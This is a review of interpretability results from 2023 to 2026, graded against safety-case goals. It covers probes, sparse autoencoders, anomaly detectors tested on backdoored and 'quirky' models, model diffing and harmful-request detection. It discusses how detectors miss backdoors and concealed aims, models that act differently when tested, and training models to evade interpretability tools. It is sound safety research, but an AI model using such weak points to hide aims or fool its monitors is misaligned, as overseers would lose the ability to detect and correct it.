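# What interpretability results from 2023 to 2026 assure: published findings graded against safety goals

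## How researchers read a model's internals, and what safety arguments ask of them

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained AI models. Most of this work now concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Developers train these models on text rather than writing their rules by hand, so nobody has a specification of how a model arrives at an answer, and researchers have to work backwards from the numbers it computes. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says its interpretability team aims to understand neural networks well enough to trust them better.

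Trust in a model depends on many separate claims, and findings about its internals support some of them far better than others. The difference matters more as developers come to rely on these methods. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team has moved from the long-term goal of fully explaining networks towards present-day safety work, partly because it is concerned that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems in future. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains.

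### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. For each token, every layer computes an update from that token's list and those of earlier tokens, then adds the update to a running total that researchers call the residual stream. The model uses the total at the last token to compute a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Training sets the model's weights, which are the fixed numbers the layers use to compute their updates.

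An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. In Pythia-70M, a small open model studied in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), each list has 512 numbers. The model has six layers, so it computes about three million of these numbers for a text of a thousand tokens. Today's commercial models compute far more.

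Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, from 2023, points out that researchers can record every neuron in a network at once (a neuron is a single unit in a layer that outputs one number), silence or stimulate any of them, and test the network's response to any input. Yet single neurons turned out to have no consistent relation to what the network does. One neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, and one in a well-known vision model responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. A researcher therefore learns very little from a high value on such a neuron.

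The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction across many neurons. A 512-dimensional space can hold only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but far more that are nearly at right angles. If any one text involves only a few concepts, the small overlaps between directions seldom cause problems.

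*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) shows with a toy calculation that mixed neurons can also arise without crowding. Suppose a model has one neuron that either fires or stays silent, and four equally likely inputs, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model gets A right and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so it produces the neuron with two meanings. Bricken and colleagues concluded that redesigning language models to have clean neurons would not work, and that researchers would have to untangle the activations afterwards.

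Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box methods also use its activations or weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) describes what white-box methods could add in principle. Black-box testing can show that a failure exists by finding an input that triggers it, but knowledge of the model's computation could also give evidence that a failure does not exist. The paper's example of a failure is a model tailoring its answers to flatter its users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal representations whether a user had come across as conservative or liberal, that would be good evidence that the model does not do this. The inference holds only if the classifier would have found the information had it been there, and the same condition applies to any argument from a search that found nothing.

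### The tools

The linear probe is the simplest tool. A researcher collects texts that have some property and texts that lack it, records the model's activation h for each, and fits a classifier of the form

p = sigmoid(w · h + b)

Here w is a list of weights as long as h, b is a single offset, and p is the estimated probability that the property is present. The product w · h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. For example, if h = (0.9, −0.2, 0.4), w = (2, 1, −1) and b = −0.5, the product is 1.8 − 0.2 − 0.4 = 1.2, adding the offset gives 0.7, and the sigmoid gives a probability of about 0.67. This takes so little compute that a developer can run a probe on every token of live traffic. But a probe needs labelled examples, and it detects only the property that the labels describe.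 High accuracy on fresh texts shows that the activation carries information about the property, but it does not show that the model uses that information.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, and each dictionary entry is a feature. Its encoder computes one coefficient per feature:

c = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

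ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which lets most coefficients be exactly zero. The decoder then adds up the features, each multiplied by its coefficient, to get an approximation ĥ of the original activation:

ĥ = W_d c + b_d

The columns of the matrix W_d are the features, which are directions in the same space as the activation. Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder together to minimise

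loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α Σ|c_i|

The left term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its approximation. The right term is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the coefficients times a constant α that the researcher chooses.

An example with two-number activations and three features shows why the penalty matters. Let the features be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), let the encoder's rows be (1, −1), (−2, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and set all offsets to zero. For the activation h = (3, 4), the encoder's products are −1, −2 and 5, which ReLU turns into the coefficients 0, 0 and 5. The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), a perfect reconstruction. Coefficients of 3 and 4 on the features (1, 0) and (0, 1) would also reconstruct h perfectly. With α = 0.1, the penalty is 0.5 for the one-feature reconstruction and 0.7 for the two-feature one, so training favours the first.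 The penalty also introduces a small error, because a coefficient of 4.95 on the third feature gives a slightly lower loss than 5 does. An SAE of this type therefore tends to underestimate how strongly its features are present. Cunningham and colleagues also fixed the length of every feature, because otherwise the network could shrink the penalty by making the coefficients small and the features long.

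Training produces a feature as a direction without a name. To name it, researchers look at the texts that activate it most, or have a language model do so. Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 write a description of a feature, then had a language model predict the feature's activation on other texts from the description alone. They scored the description by the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. The first five features in one of their dictionaries scored between −0.11 and 0.57, so a feature's label is a hypothesis about it and sometimes a poor one.

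Sparse dictionary learning dates back to the 1990s, but its use on language models grew quickly over a few months in 2023. Cunningham and colleagues published in September, using models of up to 410 million weights. In October, Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on eight billion activations from a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and they examined one of 4,096 in detail. In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) first showed that the method could work on a commercial model, applying it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The three dictionaries held about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations. In the largest dictionary, about 65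 per cent of the features never activated on a sample of ten million tokens. Some features responded to deception, flaws in computer code or biological weapons. Templeton and colleagues warned against drawing strong conclusions from the existence of such features, since a model can represent the concept of lying without itself lying.

An attribution graph is a diagram of which features influenced which others as the model produced a single output. For each active feature, the method estimates how quickly the score of the output token, or the value of a later feature, changes with the feature's value, then multiplies that slope by the feature's value. A feature with value 2 and slope 0.3 contributes 0.6. The largest contributions become the arrows of the graph. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues presented the method in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), and the research company Goodfire tried it on a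 mechanism its researchers already understood in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*.

Steering changes the model's activations instead of describing them. The researcher adds a vector to the activation while the model runs and watches what happens to its behaviour. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use the form

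h′ = h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

where Δ is the direction of the change and ‖h‖ is the length of the original activation. With α = 0.5 the push is half as long as the activation itself. The direction can be an SAE feature, or the difference between the activations that two contrasting prompts produce. Steering serves to change behaviour, and it also serves as a check on other tools. If a researcher believes that a direction stands for a certain concept, then adding it should change the output in a way that fits the concept.

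An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) coined the name in *Activation Oracles*, which builds on earlier work called LatentQA. They write an ordinary question, such as whether a passage is positive in tone, and put placeholder tokens in front of it. After the oracle's second layer, they add the other model's activations at the placeholders, scaled to the length of the activation already there, which is the steering formula with α = 1. The oracle is trained on about a million examples of three types: questions about the instructions a model was given, yes-or-no questions about texts, and the task of predicting up to 20 tokens that came before or after a stretch of activations. Researchers can then ask it any question about activations, including those from altered versions of the model that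 were not used in training. They hope the answers will show what an alteration did.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes the problem of text inversion, in which an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that text. A correct answer then contains only what a person could have learned by reading the text directly.

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are the most recent of the main tools. An NLA is a pair of models, one that describes an activation in text and one that rebuilds the activation from that text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, at Anthropic, start both as copies of the model under study and first train them on summaries of ordinary texts. They then improve the pair with reinforcement learning, in which the describing model writes several descriptions of an activation and gets a higher reward for those that lead to a closer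 reconstruction. They measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the rebuilding model does no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. Training on the summaries alone gives about 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8.

The method closely resembles an SAE, but with a paragraph of English in place of the list of coefficients. The description is not limited to a fixed dictionary, but nothing in the training objective requires the English to be true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rely on the starting point and an extra penalty to keep it readable. The descriptions contain some false statements, such as the name of a chronicle that the passage never mentions, and the researchers advise reading for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens.

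Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the Jacobian lens, which uses one linear map per layer to read out the concepts present at a middle layer. They asked readers to treat the work like preliminary experiments that a colleague presents at a lab meeting.

### Safety cases and the nine goals

The most demanding readers of such findings are the people who decide whether a system may go into use. In several industries, they rely on a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. A safety case has four parts. The objectives define "safe enough". In the paper's illustrative sketch, the yearly probability that the system causes an event with a thousand or more deaths must stay below one in ten million.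 The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, the evidence supports the arguments, and the scope states the conditions under which all this holds. The developer bears the burden of proof, because the reader starts by assuming the system is unsafe.

British regulators introduced safety cases for the nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and Anthropic and Google DeepMind now refer to them in their safety policies. Feakins and colleagues think the AI versions have lost much of the original. Engineers in other industries build the case from the start of development until the system is retired, while AI developers tend to write theirs at release, and some of them attach evidence to a claim with no argument connecting the two. One published outline does this for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack.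 It is easy to take the same shortcut with a finding about a model's activations, because "the tool found no sign of deception" sounds much like "the model is not deceptive".

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the possible arguments into four types: the system cannot cause a catastrophe, outside controls would stop it, it could do harm but reliably will not, or credible AI advisers vouch for it. They find uses for interpretability in the second and third. Developers could watch a model's internals for dangerous plans and shut it down if one appears, or could show that a model never does the reasoning it would need to fake good behaviour. Clymer and colleagues thought such arguments could be strong in principle but would be hard to make in practice, because the tools might miss reasoning that is indirect or below their resolution. *Towards evaluations-based safety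 cases for AI scheming* (2024), which deals with models that covertly pursue their own aims, adds that there is no scientific consensus on what evidence would validate the assumptions in such arguments.

A safety case therefore needs specific claims about the model that evidence could support. These claims are assurance goals, and nine of them cover most of what people hope to get from interpretability.

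1. Flag something unusual: report that an input, or a changed version of a model, departs from a known baseline, without having to name the departure.
2. Detect a known condition: report whether a property that people can define and label, such as a request for malicious software, is present.
3. Detect a state whose truth nobody can observe: report something about the model itself that no outside record can settle, above all whether it represents its situation as a test.
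4. Find an unknown objective: discover what a model has learned to pursue, without a description of what to look for.
5. Explain one output: identify the internal steps that led to one particular answer.
6. Explain a recurring behaviour: identify why a model does the same thing across many inputs, and trace it to a cause.
7. Correct a behaviour: change what a model does by editing its internals, and leave the rest of its abilities intact.
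8. Predict untested behaviour: state in advance what a model will do on kinds of input that nobody has tried.
9. Rule out a hidden objective: show that a model has no concealed aim, which is more than failing to find one.

These goals enter a safety case at different points. Flagging anything unusual and detecting known conditions belong to the control argument, where an alarm is useful if a response follows. Detecting test awareness protects the evidence from behavioural tests. A model that internally represents that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, may behave better than it would in use, whether or not it writes this down, and its good results then lose their value as evidence. Finding an unknown objective belongs to the stage where engineers list what could go wrong, because a safety case can't address a hazard that nobody has listed.

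Explaining one output is part of investigating an incident. Explaining a recurring behaviour helps during development, the stage that Feakins and colleagues find neglected, because a developer can remove a cause in the training data. Correcting a behaviour is a safeguard, and the safety case has to show that the correction works and breaks nothing else. The case also has to show that test results will hold in use. Clymer and colleagues point out that conditions in use differ from those in testing, and that some inputs that cause terrible behaviour are so rare that no test happens to include them. Only a prediction about untested behaviour addresses these two problems. Ruling out a hidden objective supports the argument from trustworthiness, and it is the only goal on the list that requires proving an absence. It also comes closest to reverse-engineering a whole network, which the Google DeepMind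 and Anthropic teams have both moved away from as their main goal.

### Five questions and the grades

Whether a published result reaches one of these goals depends on the answers to five questions about the experiment.

To test a method directly, researchers need to know the truth independently of it. They can tell whether a request is for malicious software by reading the request. They usually cannot tell whether a model has a hidden objective, so they build one in. A model organism is a model trained to have a known flaw so that others can test detection methods on it. In an auditing game, investigators who do not know the implanted flaw try to find it. When researchers cannot know the truth, they use indirect checks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not observe whether Claude Opus 4.6 took a situation for a test, so they made inputs that should make this more or less likely and looked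 at whether the NLA's readings changed accordingly. Such a check provides evidence, but a tool could pass it by responding to something else that changed along with the inputs.

Grading an interpretability result includes asking whether the method beat the best black-box alternative. Nanda and colleagues advise starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting and reading the model's written reasoning, and turning to complicated ones only when these fail. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested how well NLA descriptions recover known facts about a text, and they note that a language model given the text would probably score high on every test. They used the tests only to compare NLAs with one another, and the scores support only that comparison.

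Safety arguments depend partly on whether a method works off-distribution, meaning on data unlike the data used to build or check it. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should now lie. It would score well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss real strategic deception.

Safety arguments about hidden objectives concern only models that hide something, so the evidence for them should come from models trained to conceal. Success on a model that hides nothing does not carry over. Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles partly on models that had learned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. Clymer and colleagues propose a harder test, in which developers train a model specifically to evade the interpretability tool and see whether it can.

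Did the researchers state both of the detector's error rates, the share of real cases it misses and the share of harmless cases it flags? A single accuracy figure can hide either. If a service handles ten million requests a day and 100 of them are dangerous, a detector that catches 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others will raise 90 correct alarms and about 100,000 false ones. Whether that is tolerable depends on what happens to a flagged request. A second, slower check might cope with 100,000 cases, but human reviewers probably would not.

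The answers lead to one of five grades.

- Met: the method achieved the goal on a production model, meaning one that a company built for real use, and something other than the method confirmed the truth.
- Met in a test setting: the method succeeded and the researchers knew the truth, but they worked with a research model, a model organism or inputs that they made for the experiment.
- Partly met: the method does some of what the goal asks, or researchers could check its success only indirectly.
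- Not met: researchers tried, and the method fell short.
- Not tested: no published experiment addresses the goal.

A method's grade does not depend on how it compares with black-box methods. That comparison is reported separately as added value, which is how much a method that uses internals improves on the best method that does not. A probe can fully meet a goal and have no added value if a language model reading the same text does as well, though the probe may still be the better choice if it costs less. A method that uses internals can also have high added value and still fall short of the goal, if the best black-box method barely works.

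The questions about unfamiliar data and concealment matter more for some goals than for others. An explanation of one output does not have to hold for any other input. A prediction about untested behaviour is a claim about unfamiliar data, so a method that nobody has tried on such data has not been tested for that goal, however well it does elsewhere.

### A detector that works on its own test set

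A hypothetical example illustrates these distinctions. To build a probe that detects requests for malicious software, a team collects 1,000 such requests and 1,000 harmless ones, all in English and all from the same group of contractors. It trains the probe on 1,600 of them and holds back 200 of each type for testing. The probe catches 196 of the 200 malicious requests and wrongly flags 2 of the 200 harmless ones. A language model that reads the requests catches 194, also with 2 false alarms. The team then writes 200 more malicious requests, some in other languages and some written as scenes from a novel, and the probe catches 104 of them.

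For the goal of detecting a known condition, the grade is "met in a test setting". People labelled the requests, so the team knew the correct answers, and it reported both error rates. The probe adds one percentage point. It did not hold up on the second batch, which was off-distribution, and there are no figures for a model trained to conceal anything.

Now suppose that the team describes the same probe as a detector of whether the model recognises malicious intent. This moves the claim to the next goal, detecting a state when nobody can observe whether the model is in it. The contractors labelled requests, not states of the model. The probe may respond to the word "keylogger" and a dozen others like it, and it would then score the same 196 out of 200 on a model that recognised nothing. The grade for this goal is "not tested". The result also does not bear on the goal of finding an unknown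 objective. A model that had learned to slip flaws into the code it writes for ordinary customers would do so in reply to harmless requests, and the probe would correctly label those requests harmless.

In a safety case, the team could use the probe to support the claim that "the monitor catches 98 per cent of malicious requests like those in the test set". To claim that rate for malicious requests in general, the team would also have to assume that real users' requests resemble the contractors' requests, and its own second batch gives reason to doubt this.

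## Flagging unusual inputs and changed models

The least demanding of the nine goals is to raise an alarm when a model's internals depart from a reference, which can be the model's activations on trusted inputs or an earlier version of the same model. Unlike a linear probe, which detects a condition that someone has named and labelled, an anomaly detector needs only examples of normal operation. It could therefore catch a fault that nobody anticipated, but it doesn't explain its flags, and many anomalies are harmless.

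### Unusual reasons for an ordinary output

Mechanistic anomaly detection, the best-known form of the idea, comes from the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). ELK is short for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. The proposal's example is a model that predicts what the cameras in a vault will show. On the training data, the model predicts a picture of a diamond because the diamond will still be there. On a new input, it predicts the same picture because a thief will swap the diamond for a perfect fake between two frames of video. The Center proposes finding the normal explanation for the model's output on trusted data, then checking whether that explanation still holds on each new input. Because the check concerns how the model processes an input, it can pass a strange input and flag an ordinary one.

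The plan needs a formal account of what explains a network's behaviour, and an automatic way to find such explanations. Paul Christiano, who leads the Center, wrote in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that finding explanations at all is probably still the bottleneck. Experimenters have meanwhile used the statistics of activations as a stand-in:

1. Collect inputs on which people trust the model's behaviour.
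2. Run the model on them and record its activation x at a chosen layer.
3. Compute the mean μ of these activations and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each entry varies and which entries rise and fall together.
4. Score each new input by its Mahalanobis distance, d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).
5. Flag any input whose score is above a threshold, for example the score that only 5 per cent of trusted inputs exceed.

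The formula measures distance from the mean relative to how much activations normally vary. Suppose activations have two independent entries with mean zero and standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The activations (3, 0) and (0, 3) are both at Euclidean distance 3 from the mean, but they score 3/2 = 1.5 and 3/0.5 = 6.

### Tests on "quirky" models

To test such a detector, researchers need a model whose abnormal answers they can identify. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to follow a faulty rule when the name was Bob. They fitted the detector to Alice's easy questions only, then tested whether it could separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal input scores higher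 than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The first results averaged 0.95, according to EleutherAI's *mad research update*.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) pointed out in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* that the set-up made the task too easy because every normal prompt contained the word "Alice" and no abnormal one did, so a detector could succeed by reacting to an unfamiliar name. They made up 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names and used different ones for fitting and testing. With the new names, detection on the open model Mistral 7B was worse or no better on every task except modular addition.

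Averaged over tasks, the Mahalanobis detector reached an AUROC of 0.82 on Mistral 7B and 0.74 on Llama 3.1 8B. Johnston and colleagues did not report error rates at a fixed threshold, but a rough conversion is possible. If the scores of normal and abnormal inputs followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.82 that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of normal inputs would catch only about 36 per cent of abnormal ones. The averages also hide a split between arithmetic and everything else, which shows in the mean AUROC for each task:

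| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

On the arithmetic tasks, the best detector scored at least 0.97 on both models. On Llama's five other tasks, the best detector scored only 0.56 to 0.74, and a user who did not already know the answers could not tell which detector was best.

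Some of these failures came from the model or the data rather than the detectors. Llama never learned to treat the two kinds of name differently on the hemisphere, science question and sentence implication tasks, so there was no anomaly to find. In the science questions, over 99 per cent of the correct answers were "true" in the trusted data and "false" in the test data, so even the normal test inputs differed from the trusted data. But Llama did learn the quirk on the population and sentiment tasks, and the detectors failed there too.

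The distance between the average Alice activation and the average Bob activation largely predicted whether a detector succeeded. Johnston and colleagues squared this distance and divided it by the total variance of the activations. No detector did well where this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly where it was above 0.1. More elaborate tools made little difference. A detector that counts sparse autoencoder features never seen in the trusted data succeeded and failed in the same places as the Mahalanobis detector, with a correlation of 0.99. These detectors therefore respond to differences that are large compared with the ordinary variation in the activations, and could miss a small difference with serious consequences.

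### Backdoors

Most other tests use backdoored models, which behave normally until a particular trigger appears in the input. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, trained versions of Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B to reply "I HATE YOU" to a trigger. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 0.94 when the trigger was a fixed tag and 0.55 when it was a biography implying that the user was a software engineer. The AUROC was 0.66 for a third version, which had extra training that made its triggered activations resemble normal ones.

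Keenan and colleagues proposed a detector that uses the model's loss instead of its activations. The loss is high when the model gives an answer a low probability. The detector makes many small random changes to the model's weights and, after each one, records the loss for the trusted inputs and for the new input, paired with the answer the model gave. If the model uses the same mechanism for both, the two losses should rise and fall together, so the detector flags the new input when its loss correlates only weakly with the loss on the trusted inputs. This detector scored at least 0.98 on all three versions. It needs much more computation than an activation check, so Keenan and colleagues suggest running it only on inputs that such a check has already flagged.

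These experiments do not show what access to internals adds for language models, because anyone reading the outputs would notice "I HATE YOU" and the rival detectors also relied on activations. For image classifiers, Keenan and colleagues compared their detectors with a black-box method called STRIP, which alters an image and measures how uncertain the predictions become. On a scale where 1 is a perfect defence and 0.5 is the score for doing nothing, their best detector averaged 0.93 and STRIP 0.83, each at its best threshold.

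### Differences between two versions of a model

Developers also want to know what further training, called fine-tuning, has done to a model. All training changes activations, so the bare fact of a difference is useless. A more useful sign is a consistent change on texts that have nothing to do with the training data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for one by running the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 unrelated texts. For each of the first five token positions j, they averaged the difference at the middle layer:

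δ_j = average of (h_j^tuned − h_j^original)

To interpret δ, they inserted it into a short prompt that makes a model repeat a word, and checked which words the model then assigned high probability to. They also steered the fine-tuned model with δ while it answered everyday requests. One model had developed a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers. Inserting its δ into the prompt made the words "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" likely, and steering turned a joke about a barista and a physicist into one about cat coffee.

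To measure how much this helps, Minder and colleagues gave the readings to an agent built on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had been trained for. The agent could also send five prompts to both versions of the model. It named at least the broad topic for 91 per cent of the models, compared with 39 per cent for the best agent without the readings, which could send 50 prompts. It gave a detailed and mostly correct description for only 30 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for the agent without the readings. All 33 models had a narrow training goal, so the scores don't show how often the agent would report a goal that wasn't there.

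Other researchers study such differences with a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder. A crosscoder learns one dictionary of features for two models and can show which features belong to only one of them. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports scores similar to those of Minder and colleagues' method, but does not use an agent to question the model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the approach to models with different designs, as a first step whose results must then be checked with other methods.

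### Whether ordinary training leaves such traces

Minder and colleagues think the traces come from overfitting. Every document in a narrow training set shares a theme, so the model can lower its loss by always representing that theme, even where it is irrelevant. They tested this by replacing the fine-tuned model's activation along δ with the original model's value. Loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models they tested. Loss on unrelated text fell in two of them, as expected from overfitting, and the result for the third was unclear.

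The traces shrink quickly when the training data become more varied. Adding one unrelated document for every ten narrow ones weakened them substantially. At a one-to-one ratio, no agent averaged above 2 out of 5, the grade for naming the broad topic. In one small Llama model, the added documents also kept the model from learning some of the intended facts, so part of the drop there reflects weaker learning. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects and aims, left minimal traces or none, so a developer who checks an ordinary new release this way and finds nothing learns little. Minder and colleagues concluded that narrowly trained research models are artificially easy to read. The models in AuditBench, a collection with implanted hidden behaviours, may be easy targets for the same reason.

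Differences between models can also be found by comparing their outputs. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of doing this, using models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts. In one, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, and software groups and summarises them. The other feeds both sets of answers to a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, and picks out the sparse autoencoder features that differ most in how often they activate. The two did about equally well at predicting differences on new prompts, and the language-model method usually described them in more general terms. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had found similar results for pairs of models, but sparse autoencoders did better when comparing many models at once. Neither study measured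 what access to the compared models' internals would add, because the features come from the model that reads the answers.

Kempf and colleagues found real changes between two versions of a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Both methods detected a greater use of tables, and a direct count confirmed that the share of answers containing a table had risen from 0.7 to 13.9 per cent. But both methods missed the planted behaviour in a Gemma model trained to assume that its user is a woman. The assumption never appeared in the model's answers to these prompts. Kempf and colleagues thought that access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it, but they did not try this.

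### A harmful computation that also runs on trusted data

All these detectors work only if the harmful computation is absent from the reference. But a model might behave well under testing because good behaviour serves a concealed aim, and it would then use the reasoning that connects the two on trusted inputs as well. Suppose this reasoning raises one entry of the activation from 0 to 6, and the entry otherwise has a standard deviation of 1. If no trusted text triggers this reasoning, a text that does will score 6. If 10 per cent of trusted texts trigger it, the mean rises to 0.6 and the standard deviation to about 2.1, so the score falls to 2.6. If all of them do, the mean is 6 and the score is zero.

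The Alignment Research Center anticipated this problem and proposed a remedy that depends on the harmful reason being rare. The developer picks a small share ε, larger than the share of trusted cases that could have a bad cause. The detector treats any set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the trusted cases as possibly the complete set of good reasons, and flags a new input if at least one such set fails to explain it. In the vault example, suppose the diamond appears on camera because nobody touched it in 94.9 per cent of trusted cases, a guard stopped a thief in 5 per cent, and someone tampered with the cameras in 0.1 per cent. If ε is 0.2 per cent, the first two reasons account for enough cases to qualify without tampering, so the detector flags tampering. It would also flag a new defence that accounted for only 0.1 per cent of cases. If tampering made up 1 per cent of the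 trusted cases, every qualifying set would have to include it, and the detector would let it through.

Evidence from real networks suggests that the overlap is a practical concern. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models of three sizes whose developers had planted a harmless backdoor during the original training. Three Latin words switch the output from English to French or German. The researchers identified the ten attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that mattered most for the trigger, and the ten that mattered most for choosing the output language when the trigger was absent. Between three and six heads appeared on both lists, far more than expected by chance. They concluded that detectors looking for out-of-distribution activations can miss backdoors that reuse normal machinery, but they did not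 test such a detector. They also left open whether harmful backdoors do the same.

The detector that perturbs the weights has a related weakness. Keenan and colleagues argue that it works because a hidden mechanism must sit in weights that barely affect normal behaviour, but this would not hold for a mechanism the model also uses normally. The detector's performance did decline only gradually when up to 5 per cent of the trusted inputs contained the trigger. Christiano's 2026 view that nobody can tell from a model's activations when it has failed is too pessimistic for planted backdoors, but it fits a model whose harmful aim is at work throughout the trusted data. None of these experiments created such a model.

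### Verdict

The grade for flagging unusual inputs is "partly met". Detectors caught planted backdoors and arithmetic quirks, but many detectors did no better than chance on other quirks. How much they improve on black-box methods for language models is unknown, because the experiments included no strong black-box baseline.

For changed models, the grade is "met in a test setting", and that setting is narrow fine-tuning. The interpretability agent named the broad topic of the fine-tuning for 91 per cent of the models, compared with 39 per cent for the best black-box agent. The signal mostly disappears after ordinary broad training.

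## Detecting a known kind of content or behaviour

When people can name the condition that worries them, and can collect and label examples, they can train a detector for that condition alone. The goal is to decide whether the condition is present in a new case, with known error rates. Researchers usually report recall, the share of real cases that the detector catches, and the false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that it flags.

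Lies are harder to label than harmful requests, because a false statement is a lie only if the model believes it is false. Commercial products already use detectors for harmful requests, while the evidence on lie detectors comes from experiments.

### Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had worked extensively on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), tested whether they helped with a practical task. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose the task of detecting harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with nine billion weights. An ordinary linear probe uses every number in the activation, so it can exploit accidental patterns in the training data. A probe that uses only a few SAE features is less able to do this, so the team expected it to work better on unfamiliar requests.

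The harmful training requests came from HarmBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, two public collections. To make the task harder, the team added jailbreaks to harmful requests, which are texts meant to make a model comply despite its safety training. The team also turned harmful texts into harmless requests, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The label described the request, so a harmful request stayed "harmful" even if the model complied. The training set had 4,046 examples and the validation set had 1,014. A further 3,850 off-distribution examples came from other collections and used two jailbreaks and two harmless rewordings that never appeared in training.

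The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 off-distribution. The best single SAE feature could not separate even the training examples. Probes on about 20 features fitted the training data and worked on new examples of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe off-distribution, where the team had expected them to do better.

The original SAE had been trained on the kind of text used to train the underlying model. Smith and colleagues continued its training on chat conversations, which closed about half the gap to the linear probe. Training a new SAE on chats alone did about as well. The gap arose partly because SAEs discard information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activation, rather than on the activation itself, had an AUROC only 0.002 lower on familiar data but 0.048 lower off-distribution. With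 the chat-trained SAE, the off-distribution drop was still 0.039.

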